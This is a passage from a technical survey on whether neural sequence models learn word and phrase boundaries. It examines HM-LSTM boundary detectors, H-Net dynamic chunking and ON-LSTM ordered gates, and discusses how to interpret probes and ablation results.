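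A flush is equivalent to setting every forget gate in the layer to 0. A copy is equivalent to setting every forget gate to 1 and every input gate to 0, and freezing the layer's output. A plain LSTM could approximate either operation, but hundreds of separate gates would have to change together.

A layer keeps some information about the past after a flush because its previous hidden activations still feed its gates and candidate. After a boundary, it also receives the hidden activations of the layer above, which supply longer-term context.

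### Training a yes-or-no decision

Each detector computes a weighted sum $s$ of its inputs and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{z} = \max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{as + 1}{2}\right)\right)$$

It fires if $\tilde{z}$ is above 0.5. The constant $a$ sets the slope.

Rounding to 0 or 1 makes the detector hard to train. If $a$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.2, then $\tilde{z}$ is 0.6 and the detector outputs 1. Raising $s$ to 0.21 does not change the output, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the weights.

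Chung and colleagues got around this with a straight-through estimator. The network predicts with the rounded value but computes the gradient as if the output were $\tilde{z}$, which changes by $a/2$ for each unit of $s$. If a lower output would have reduced the error, training lowers $s$ a little, and after enough such adjustments the detector stops firing in that context. The gradient is only approximate because it is calculated for a different function from the one used to predict.

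Raising the slope $a$ during training makes the two functions more alike. With $a = 1$, $\tilde{z}$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $s$ goes from −1 to 1. With $a = 5$, it makes the same climb between −0.2 and 0.2, which is much closer to a sudden jump. On the Penn Treebank, Chung and colleagues started $a$ at 1 and added 0.04 after each pass through the text, up to a maximum of 5. This "slope annealing" improved the score from 1.25 to 1.24 bits per character. A version whose detectors could output any value between 0 and 1 scored 1.27.

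### Where the detectors fired

These were strong scores in 2016. The plain LSTM that Chung and colleagues trained for comparison reached 1.29 on the Penn Treebank. On Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text, the HM-LSTM's 1.29 was the best published result at the time.

Chung and colleagues plotted the detectors' outputs over passages of 270 characters. The first detector tended to fire at a space or just after one. It also fired inside some words, splitting "telephone" after "tele". Many endings can follow "tele", so Chung and colleagues suggest that the network partly uses surprise to place boundaries, as in Elman's experiment. The second detector's boundaries were harder to interpret. It divided one sentence into "consumers may", "want to move their telephones a" and "little closer to the tv set", followed by another segment. In this passage the second layer updated 56 times, or about once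 every 5 characters, and the third updated 9 times, or about once every 30.

The training objective did not limit how often a detector could fire. Firing at every character would have constantly given the upper layers new information, but each firing would have erased what the lower layer had accumulated. Chung and colleagues think this erasure kept the boundaries spaced apart.

Chung and colleagues describe the structure as emerging without explicit boundary information. The network received no boundary labels, but the text contains spaces, and the first detector may simply react to them. The split in "telephone" is better evidence of learning, because no visible mark separates the word's parts. The second detector also passed over most spaces, so it must have used something else. But these are individual examples. Chung and colleagues did not score the boundaries against marked words or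 phrases, or train the network on text without spaces.

Their handwriting experiment has the same weakness. The network predicted the path of a pen, and they used a plot to compare its segments with the writer's strokes. But the input at every step included whether the pen had left the paper, which marks the end of a stroke.

### A reproduction with different segments

Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM*, tried to reproduce these results with code from Chung and colleagues. The code lacked some features that the original paper describes. Kádár and colleagues added two that mattered a great deal: layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values at each step, and a schedule that shrinks weight adjustments later in training.

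The table gives their scores on the Penn Treebank (lower is better) and the share of characters at which each detector fired. Every network below the second row has both added features.

| Network | Bits per character | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM-LSTM without either feature | 1.39 | 23% | 15% |
| HM-LSTM with the schedule only | 1.32 | 25% | 16% |
| HM-LSTM with both | 1.27 | 42% | 9% |
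| – with half the slope | 1.27 | 31% | 21% |
| – without input from the layer above | 1.28 | 64% | 28% |
| – with a simpler output stage | 1.25 | 64% | 31% |
| – with simple recurrence in place of LSTM updates | 1.40 | 0% | 100% |
| Plain LSTM | 1.32 | – | – |
| Plain LSTM with a simpler output stage | 1.26 | – | – |

The original output stage uses extra gates to weight the three layers before each prediction. Replacing it with a single layer of weights helped the plain LSTM more than the HM-LSTM, narrowing the gap between them from 0.05 to 0.01. On Text8, the HM-LSTM scored 1.36 and the plain LSTM 1.37. The boundary detectors therefore contributed little to prediction in these experiments. The LSTM updates mattered much more, since the first detector never fired without them.

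Kádár and colleagues could not reproduce the original segments either. They judged the segments from plotted examples and firing rates and did not score them against word boundaries, but in some networks the firing rates are too high for a close match. In the HM-LSTM that predicted best, the detector fired on 64% of characters. Roughly one character in six of English text is a space, so the detector's precision could be at most about 26%, and its F1 at most 0.41 even if it found every word end. At a firing rate of 42%, the maximum F1 is 0.57.

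Halving the slope left the score at 1.27 but more than doubled how often the second detector fired. Kádár and colleagues conclude that segmentation and prediction quality were not closely related. Their networks may have differed from the originals in ways that affect the segments, because they kept the slope fixed during training and the original paper omits details such as the starting weights. But if such details can change the segments this much, the word-like boundaries in the original plots are weak evidence that networks generally learn word boundaries by predicting characters.

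### Why ordinary gates may not take on this role

In an HM-LSTM, the upper layer receives input from the lower layer only when the lower layer's boundary detector fires. The network therefore has to divide the text to use its upper layers, and training can then adjust the divisions to reduce the prediction error. In a plain LSTM, the upper layer receives the lower layer's hidden activations at every character, and each cell can keep or drop its content independently of the others, so training could reduce the error without the gates learning a shared set of boundaries.

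The plain LSTM may have scored 1.26 because its forget gates learned resets that served the same purpose as the detectors, or it may have predicted well without such resets. Kádár and colleagues did not record the gates, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Recording the HM-LSTM's forget gates would not resolve this, because a flush or a copy bypasses them. It would be more useful to train both networks on the same text without spaces, then compare the HM-LSTM's detectors with the plain LSTM's forget gates at the true word ends.

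### Dynamic chunking

Learned boundaries have since returned in much larger models that read text as bytes (one for an English letter, usually three for a Chinese character). *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced one such model, H-Net. A small network reads every byte, and a component called the router marks some positions as boundaries. Only the vectors at those positions go on to a large transformer, which does most of the computation. As in the HM-LSTM, a boundary controls when information moves up a level.

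The router compares the small network's outputs at neighbouring bytes:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t \cdot k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t \rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1} \rVert}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned transformations of the outputs at the current and previous byte. The value of $p_t$ ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 1 when they point in opposite directions. The router marks a boundary when $p_t$ is at least 0.5.

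To make this trainable, H-Net blends the transformer's output $y_j$ for each chunk with the result for the chunk before it:

$$\bar{y}_j = P_j\,y_j + (1 - P_j)\,\bar{y}_{j-1}$$

$P_j$ is the router's value at the boundary that produced chunk $j$. The formula has the same form as a GRU update, and it lets the prediction error adjust the router gradually. Training also includes a penalty that pushes the share of boundaries towards a target, such as one byte in six. Hwang and colleagues warn that without this penalty the model might mark nearly every byte or far too few. The designers therefore partly set the number of boundaries, and the prediction error mainly influences where they go.

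In English, an H-Net with one level of chunking placed most of its boundaries at spaces. Among the smaller models, a version that cut the text every six bytes reached 0.780 bits per byte, while one that cut at spaces and similar characters and one that learned its own boundaries both reached 0.755. Well-placed boundaries clearly improved prediction, which may be why the model learned to cut at spaces, but learning them brought no gain over a simple rule. Among the larger models, the rule did slightly better, at 0.726 compared with 0.728 for learned boundaries.

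In a two-level H-Net, the lower level marked spaces and the first few letters of words, and the upper level grouped some words together, such as "the backbone". When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from an example, the boundaries often still fell between words, so the router used more than the space character. However, the router had been trained on text with spaces, and this evidence comes from plots. The two-level H-Net also predicted Chinese better than a version with rule-based boundaries (0.703 against 0.748, where lower is better), but this result does not show whether its boundaries matched Chinese words.

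### Measuring the learned boundaries

Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, tested whether boundaries come just before bytes that are hard to predict. They divided the average surprisal of the byte after a boundary by the average over all bytes. The ratio was 1.00 for cuts every five bytes and only 1.19 for an H-Net they trained. Their H-Net tended to mark the first letter of a word, so the next byte was the second letter, which is usually easier to predict than the first. The models that Hwang and colleagues plotted mostly marked the space, one byte earlier. Neitemeier and colleagues trained on a mixture of English, German, code and mathematics and used a stronger penalty on the number of boundaries, which may explain the difference.

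Small design changes also moved the boundaries. When Neitemeier and colleagues applied the blending byte by byte instead of chunk by chunk, the ratio rose to 2.61 and prediction improved from 0.670 to 0.657 bits per byte. They then simplified the model and added a penalty that favors boundaries before surprising bytes. The ratio rose to 3.04, but prediction hardly changed. In larger models, H-Net and their modified version both reached 0.613 bits per byte, with ratios of 2.0 and 3.1. As in the experiments by Kádár and colleagues, models with quite different boundaries predicted equally well.

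A high ratio does not show that boundaries match linguistic units. *H-Net++* (2025) tests the match for Persian, on 2,000 sentences in which people marked the morphemes. The basic H-Net reached an F1 of 68.4 and a modified version 73.8. Neitemeier and colleagues note that the modified model can use cues from Persian spelling, so some of these boundaries may be visible in the text. For English, *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) plots an example of its improvement, in which the standard method split "checking" after "ch" and joined the rest to "the", while the new one kept the word whole.

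Some byte-level models get their boundaries from a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into word pieces for an ordinary language model. *The Right Byte First* (2026) describes a version of H-Net built around Llama 3.2 3B. The H-Net router learned from where Llama's word pieces begin. Bolmo is another byte-level model converted from an existing one. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) compares Bolmo's boundaries with the original tokeniser's by F1 and finds almost no difference.

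## LSTMs with ordered gates and phrase structure

The HM-LSTM and H-Net have a fixed number of levels, but phrases can nest to any depth. In "the old dog chased a cat", the phrase "old dog" is part of "the old dog", which is part of the sentence. Linguists call such units constituents and draw them as a tree. When a constituent ends, every smaller one still open inside it ends too.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Neurons*, built this rule into an LSTM's gates. Their Ordered Neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM) ranks the units in each layer, and clearing one unit requires clearing every unit ranked below it. High-ranking units can therefore keep information about a whole sentence while low-ranking ones change with each word or short phrase. The network learns when to clear its units by predicting the next word, without training on parse trees.

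### A gate that rises with rank

The ranking comes from an activation function called cumax, which replaces the sigmoid in two extra gates. A softmax first turns the weighted sums $z$ into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each unit then gets the running total up to and including its own number:

$$\text{cumax}(z)_k = \sum_{j \le k} \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Here is a made-up example with five units, from the lowest rank to the highest:

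| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum $z$ | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cumax | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The softmax values are probabilities for where to split the layer into a lower part to clear and an upper part to keep. Here the upper part most likely starts at unit 3. Because a running total never falls, no unit can have a lower value than the unit below it. A hard split into 0s and 1s would be difficult to train, as the HM-LSTM's detectors are.

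### Combining the master gates with the ordinary ones

Shen and colleagues call the two extra gates the master forget gate $F$ and the master input gate $I$:

$$F_t = \text{cumax}(W_F x_t + U_F h_{t-1} + b_F)$$

$$I_t = 1 - \text{cumax}(W_I x_t + U_I h_{t-1} + b_I)$$

$F$ rises with rank, so the network keeps high-ranking content longest. $I$ falls with rank, so new content enters from the bottom, and only a word with lasting importance reaches the upper units. The ordinary gates $f$ and $i$ matter only where the two master gates overlap:

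$$\omega_t = F_t \odot I_t$$

$$\hat{f}_t = f_t \odot \omega_t + (F_t - \omega_t), \qquad \hat{i}_t = i_t \odot \omega_t + (I_t - \omega_t)$$

$$c_t = \hat{f}_t \odot c_{t-1} + \hat{i}_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

With master gates of exactly 0 or 1, this gives three kinds of treatment:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master forget gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Master input gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
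| Result | overwrite | overwrite | ordinary LSTM step | ordinary LSTM step | keep unchanged |

These are close to the HM-LSTM's flush, update and copy operations, but they apply to different parts of one layer, and the dividing lines between those parts can move at every word. In practice, groups of ten units share their master gate values, so a layer of 1,150 units has 115 values for each master gate.

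### From forgetting to a tree

If the network clears many ranks at one word, a large constituent has probably just ended and another has begun. Shen and colleagues therefore score each word by the expected split point of the master forget gate. Apart from a constant, this is the number of master gate values $D$ minus their sum:

$$s_t = D - \sum_{k=1}^{D} F_{t,k}$$

In the five-unit example, the score is 5 − 3.00 = 2.00, so the network has cleared about two of the five units.

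A procedure from an earlier paper, *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017), turns the scores into a tree. It finds the word with the highest score and makes everything before that word the left branch. The right branch pairs the word itself with everything after it. The procedure then repeats this on the words before and the words after until only single words remain.

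Suppose a network gives these scores:

| the | old | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The highest score is at "chased", so the first split gives (the old dog) (chased (a cat)). In "the old dog", the highest score is at "the". No words come before it, so the procedure separates "the" from "old dog". Two-word stretches such as "a cat" can only split one way. The result is ((the (old dog)) (chased (a cat))), the correct tree.

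### How well the trees match

Shen and colleagues trained three-layer ON-LSTMs on the Wall Street Journal text of the Penn Treebank and compared the resulting trees with the ones linguists had drawn. F1 here measures how many constituents the two trees share. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Source of the tree | Test set | Sentences of up to 10 words |
|---|---|---|
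| ON-LSTM, first layer | 20.0 ± 2.8 | 35.2 ± 4.1 |
| ON-LSTM, second layer | 47.7 ± 1.5 | 65.1 ± 1.7 |
| ON-LSTM, third layer | 36.6 ± 3.3 | 54.0 ± 3.9 |
| Always right-branching | 39.8 | 56.6 |
| Always left-branching | 9.0 | 19.6 |
| Random | 18.4 | 31.7 |

A right-branching tree splits off one word at a time from the left: (the (old (dog (chased (a cat))))). Not counting the whole sentence, it contains two of the four correct constituents, "chased a cat" and "a cat". The left-branching tree contains only "the old dog". English sentences are often close to right-branching, so always choosing the right-branching tree, whatever the words, scores 39.8, and only the second layer beats that.

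No method that always splits constituents in two can score 100, because many constituents in the treebank have three or more parts. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum possible score as 84.3.

Shen and colleagues chose their networks by perplexity, which *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2020) classes as a fully unsupervised criterion. But someone without labelled trees would not know to use the second layer, and the other two layers would have given worse trees than the fixed rule.

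Zhang (2020), in *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, repeated the experiment with five new starting points and got a mean F1 of 46.4 for the second layer, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Trees from different runs had an average F1 of 65.7 against one another, compared with 24.8 for random trees. The runs agreed with one another more than with the linguists' trees, so they shared many of their mistakes.

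The ON-LSTM's most consistent mistake was to split subordinate clauses right before the verb. In "before prices stabilize", the highest split should come before the word "before", where the clause begins, but the ON-LSTM put it before "stabilize", which broke the clause in two. Zhang checked 30 subordinate clauses, and the five networks put the highest split right before the verb in 67% to 90% of them, while the treebank never puts it there.

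According to Zhang, this happens because the gates depend only on the current and earlier words. "After" may begin a clause or a phrase like "after 2 hours", so the network does not yet have enough information to determine how much to forget, whereas a verb almost always starts a large constituent. The number units described earlier also released the subject's number at the verb, which may add to the effect. Either way, the gates follow what is useful for prediction, which only partly matches linguists' constituents.

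Noun phrases show the same mismatch. The networks found 57% of noun phrases but did badly on their internal structure, as in "the white shirt and blue jeans". Zhang suggests that "white shirt" helps to predict "blue jeans", so the network gains little by forgetting it at "and".

### Prediction and agreement

Ordering the units slightly improved prediction. The ON-LSTM reached a perplexity of 56.2 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 57.3 for a plain LSTM with the same number of layers and units. Adding noise to ordinary gates had produced a gain of about the same size.

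If the ordered gates captured phrase structure, we would expect them to help most with agreement between a subject and a distant verb. Shen and colleagues trained an ON-LSTM and a plain LSTM on 90 million words of Wikipedia and tested whether each gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

| Material between subject and verb | ON-LSTM | Plain LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None, simple sentence | 99 | 100 |
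| Prepositional phrase | 67 | 68 |
| Subject relative clause ("that likes the boys") | 66 | 60 |
| Object relative clause ("that the boys like") | 57 | 52 |
| Object relative clause without "that" | 54 | 51 |

The ON-LSTM was better at agreement across relative clauses, but not across prepositional phrases like "near the cars", and it was slightly worse on all five short-distance agreement tests. Shen and colleagues suggest that the layers had too few units to store both long-term and short-term information. The gains are only three to six points, and no figures are given for variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that the ordering improves the network's grammar.

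The benefit was clearer for an artificial language of nested logical formulas. Networks trained on formulas with at most six operations had to judge how two formulas were related. *Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reports that on formulas with 12 operations, the plain LSTM was right 69% of the time and the ON-LSTM 75%. The paper's newer design, which keeps each constituent in a separate memory slot, reached 92%.

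### The same trees from ordinary forget gates

Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, asked whether the ordered gates were necessary. They trained a plain two-layer LSTM on the same text and summed its forget gates at each word to measure how much the network was forgetting. They fed these scores into the same splitting procedure.

| Forget gates used | Test set | Up to 10 words | Test set, mirrored procedure |
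|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 43.7 | 58.4 | 31.8 |
| Second layer | 45.1 | 58.4 | 35.1 |
| Both layers | 47.0 | 60.1 | 33.8 |

The plain LSTM's score of 47.0 on the test set is within the ON-LSTM's variation between runs, but the ON-LSTM leads by five points on short sentences. The plain LSTM also predicted better, with a perplexity of 54.6, so ordered gates are not needed for good prediction either.

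This is among the most direct evidence about ordinary gates in text. The scores come from forget gates that nobody designed to mark constituents, whereas the work on syntactic depth used hidden activations. The usual language-modelling version of the Penn Treebank also has no punctuation, so the gates could not have been reacting to commas.

The gates could still have been reacting to particular words. A gate that always forgot a lot at verbs, less at "the" and least at nouns would produce the correct tree for "the old dog chased a cat" without using any context. To test this, researchers could replace each score with the word's average score over the corpus and build the trees again. If F1 stayed near 47, the gates would mostly be distinguishing types of word.

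The result for the first layer also casts doubt on Shen and colleagues' suggestion that the ON-LSTM's first and third layers parse badly because they are next to the input and the output and focus on local information. Each layer of the plain two-layer LSTM is also next to the input or the output, yet both score above 43.

### A procedure that favours English

Most of the criticism concerns the splitting procedure. When three words, A, B and C, have random scores, the procedure produces (A (B C)) if A has the highest score, because it splits off A, and also if B does, because B must begin the right branch. It produces ((A B) C) only if C has the highest score. Random scores therefore make the right-branching tree twice as likely as the left-branching one.

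The procedure cannot produce some trees. For example, the correct tree for "some trees grow branches leftwards", a sentence from Dyer and colleagues, is ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). The procedure splits the sentence before "grow" only if that word has the highest score. But it then separates "grow" from everything after it, so "grow branches" cannot form a constituent. The procedure can produce 13 of the 14 possible trees for five words, but fewer than half of the possible trees for ten words.

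It is harder to determine how much of the F1 comes from this bias. Dyer and colleagues estimated that, with random scores, the procedure would reach an F1 of 19.9 and a mirrored version that favours left-branching trees would reach 16.8. Trees drawn uniformly from all possible trees would reach 18.3. The bias alone therefore adds about 1.6 points, a small part of the F1 of 47. It could add more with real gates, because if they got the main splits right and the smaller ones at random, the procedure would tend to make the smaller ones right-branching, which suits English.

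With the plain LSTM's real gates, the mirrored procedure scored 13 points lower (33.8 against 47.0), but some of that drop must come from putting boundaries on the wrong side of a word rather than from the bias. The mirrored procedure puts the highest-scoring word at the end of the left branch, so it would first split the earlier example into "the old dog chased" and "a cat". But a forget gate that closes at "chased" clears what came before that word, so the boundary belongs before it.

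Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured the bias by reversing the word order of English, which turns right-branching trees into left-branching ones. An unbiased method should score about the same on normal and reversed English. When given random scores, the procedure that Shen and colleagues used did 3.2 points better on normal English, close to the 3.1-point gap between the two skewed simulations.

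They then trained an LSTM on each version and built trees from its hidden activations with a procedure that has no such bias. The F1 was 28.7 for normal English and 26.2 for reversed English, compared with 18.3 for random scores. The LSTM's activations therefore contain some information about phrases whichever way the language branches. But on normal English, the procedure did worse than always drawing right-branching trees, which gave an F1 of 35.8. These F1 scores were calculated over all sentences pooled together, so they are not comparable with the 47.0 above.

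The same correction would be useful for forget gates. Dyer and colleagues recommend scoring the gaps between words instead of the words, but they saw no obvious quantity in an ordinary network that would score gaps. One candidate is each word's forget score, assigned to the gap before it. The highest score at "grow" would then separate "some trees" from the rest, and a high score at "leftwards" could keep "grow branches" together. Running this version on normal and reversed English would show how much of the 47.0 depends on the original procedure.

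Later work did not settle the matter. For example, *Self-Training for Unsupervised Parsing with PRPN* (2020) calls the concerns serious but largely separate from its own question.

### Languages that branch differently

The results for other languages come mostly from PRPN, the model the splitting procedure was first designed for. PRPN calculates its scores with a small network that looks at the last few words, not from LSTM gates. Kann, Mohananey and colleagues trained it on four languages in *Neural Unsupervised Parsing Beyond English* (2019). Its average F1 was 43 for English, 41 for German, 28 for Chinese and 17 for Arabic, while trees built by repeatedly splitting the sentence in half scored between 12 and 14. A parser trained on labelled trees varied much less across the four languages, so Kann and colleagues suggested that PRPN may be inherently better suited to languages like English.

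Japanese is a stronger test because its sentences mostly branch to the left. *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* (2021) reports a score of 27.2 for PRPN on Japanese, compared with 9.8 for right-branching trees and 29.4 for left-branching trees. PRPN had therefore learned something beyond the procedure's right-branching bias, but a fixed left-branching rule still did better. For Chinese, *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) reports 36.1 for a tuned PRPN and 20.6 for right-branching trees. These results suggest that the bias limits performance on some languages but does not account for everything the model learns. They cannot show how well an LSTM's forget gates would do on Japanese or Arabic.

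### Unsupervised parsing in 2025 and 2026

The best recent methods find trees without reading them from gates. In the comparison by Yamaki and colleagues, the ON-LSTM scores 47.7, while their own model, which learns an explicit grammar of rules with probabilities, scores 64.6 on English from raw text alone and 68.1 when its training also uses paraphrases written by a large language model. Two methods that get trees with the help of pretrained language models score 52.9 and 62.8. Across ten other languages, the grammar model averages 46.4. It scores 59.5 on Japanese, and 58.9 when it reads Japanese as single characters with no word boundaries. Learning such structure is still fragile. *Probability Distribution Collapse* (2025) addresses a failure in which different grammar symbols end up with nearly identical rules. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised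 Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) trained a network to compress sentences from a small artificial grammar, and the share of grammatically valid trees ranged from 1% to 100% depending only on the random seed.

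## What a match between a gate and a boundary can prove

Most of the evidence about gates and boundaries consists of matches, in which a gate, a network unit or a score takes an unusual value where a linguistic unit ends. Visible spaces and abrupt changes in sound explain some of these matches. Even where they cannot explain a match, it may be a coincidence, or the network may not use the value.

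### Matches that arise by chance

A network with 1,000 units offers 1,000 chances of a match, and researchers usually report the best one. Suppose that none of the units has anything to do with word boundaries and that their activations are random. Over $n$ positions, a single unit's correlation with the boundaries will vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For large $n$, the strongest of the 1,000 correlations, positive or negative, will typically be about

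$$|r|_{\max} \approx \frac{3.4}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The table gives the typical size of the best correlation, with a correction for small samples.

| Positions measured | Standard deviation for one unit | Best of 1,000 unrelated units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Luck cannot explain the 0.58 that Hahn and Baroni report for their best English unit, because they measured 10,000 positions. Over only 25 letters, or about five words, the best of 1,000 meaningless units would usually beat that score. The exact figures would differ in a real network, because units resemble one another and activations at neighbouring letters are related, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

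A simple precaution is to choose the best unit on one text and measure its correlation on another. Only one unit is tested on the second text, so over 100 positions chance gives a correlation of around 0.10, instead of the 0.33 expected when the unit is chosen and measured on the same text.

Averaging a gate over the whole layer removes the choice between units, but researchers still choose which sentences to plot. Suppose a 20-word sentence has two clause boundaries. If the forget gates ignore clauses, the two lowest averages will still fall on the two boundary words in one of every 190 such sentences, on average. Li and colleagues recorded 10,000 sentence pairs for their translation network. Among 10,000 sentences like the one above, about 53 would look like perfect examples by chance. Li and colleagues may not have picked their examples because they matched, but a few plotted sentences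 cannot rule that out. Researchers can rule it out by choosing the sentences before looking at the gates.

### Control tasks

A probe that uses the whole layer does not require choosing a unit, but it can have thousands of weights. It may therefore learn the task from its training labels even if the activations contain little more than the identity of the current word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters for ELMo, an LSTM language model that reads text in both directions. Their probes had to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the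 difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

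The probe with 1,000 hidden units was almost as good at random tags as at real ones, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random version.

In the last row, a linear probe still reached 96.3% on an LSTM with random weights that read ELMo's word vectors. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word is usually right. A boundary probe could benefit similarly. The activations of an untrained character-level LSTM depend on the last few letters, so a probe could learn from them that "ing" often ends a word. Only the improvement over an untrained network is evidence of what the LSTM learned in training.

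The best control depends on which shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether copying a transformer's hidden state from one run to another will succeed, and states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. A probe that relied only on position would score equally well with real and shuffled labels. The actual probes scored higher with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

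The gates in the Chinese poetry network may follow the metre rather than the words. To test this, researchers could shuffle the word-boundary labels among lines, keeping each label at its original place in the line, and see whether a probe on the gates did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still recommends control tasks as a baseline, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but has a single tag in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe got 74.5% of random tags right, so it looked like the least selective probe tested, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum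 Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which accounts for the effort needed to predict them.

Even a probe that passes every control may rely on activations that the network does not use.

### Testing rival explanations

Probes are more informative when they compare two explanations. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, trained a GRU with 15 units to work out sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. Although the GRU was trained with the correct answers, asking how it handled the brackets is similar to asking how an LSTM handles phrases.

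The network could solve each pair of brackets separately and combine the results, which Hupkes and colleagues call the recursive strategy. Or it could use a cumulative strategy, keeping a running total and remembering whether to add or subtract the next number. After reading the 3 in 5 − (2 − 3), a network using the recursive strategy would hold −1, the value of 2 − 3. A network using the cumulative strategy would hold 6, because removing the brackets gives 5 − 2 + 3.

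Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the recursive values at every step and another to predict the cumulative ones. On sums with nine numbers, the recursive probe's predictions correlated with the correct values at 0.52, and the cumulative probe's at 0.95. They conclude that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy, though the fit was poor for sums whose brackets are nested on the right.

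If they had tested only the recursive strategy, 0.52 might have looked like moderate support for it. The two strategies sometimes give the same value (both hold 5 after the first number), so a network that follows one will partly match the other. Word boundaries and uncertainty about the next letter also overlap, so comparing a probe for each would be more useful than another score for word boundaries alone.

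Hupkes and colleagues also plotted individual units. Two changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, but one of these had almost no weight in the output layer. That unit may still have influenced other units, but its clear pattern in the plot was little evidence of its importance.

Their statistics on gates were harder to interpret. In this GRU, a high update gate keeps the old state. Most update gates were sometimes near 0 or sometimes near 1, but few did both. A gate that regularly switched between keeping and clearing its unit's content would do both, so few gates seem to have worked this way. However, a gate that cleared its unit only once in a long sum would be hard to spot.

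They also warn that probing gates requires more care than probing hidden activations. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so a linear probe is a reasonable test of what it can use. A gate affects the output only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function. A linear probe may therefore miss information in the gates, while a more powerful one may construct features that the network never uses. This makes it hard to compare Giulianelli and colleagues' scores for gates with their slightly higher scores for cell values.

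### Whether readable units matter more

A unit with an obvious meaning may be no more important than other units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image, then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose.

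In a network that recognised handwritten digits, how selectively a unit responded to one digit barely predicted the damage from removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers.

Morcos and colleagues studied networks without recurrence or gates, and did not test units that respond to smaller features. A word boundary is more like such a feature than a class of image, so their result may not apply to boundary units. The number units in the agreement experiments are a clear case of units that are easy to read and also important. But we can't assume that Hahn and Baroni's boundary unit is important just because its activations are easy to read.

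Ablation has weaknesses too. If two cells store the same information, removing either one may do no harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes to this redundancy some of the conflicting results that followed Morcos and colleagues' paper, including a study in which removing many units together suggested that selective units do help. Results also depend on the value at which a unit is fixed. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero, but Lu and colleagues suspected that fixing the number units at zero exaggerated their role.

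Ablating a trained network also cannot show whether it needed to develop selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes a penalty that makes units more or less selective during training. Researchers could similarly penalise an LSTM for forget gates that correlate with word ends. If it predicted text as well as it does without the penalty, it would not need such gates. The timing of the penalty might matter, because *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selective units in image classifiers are important early in training.

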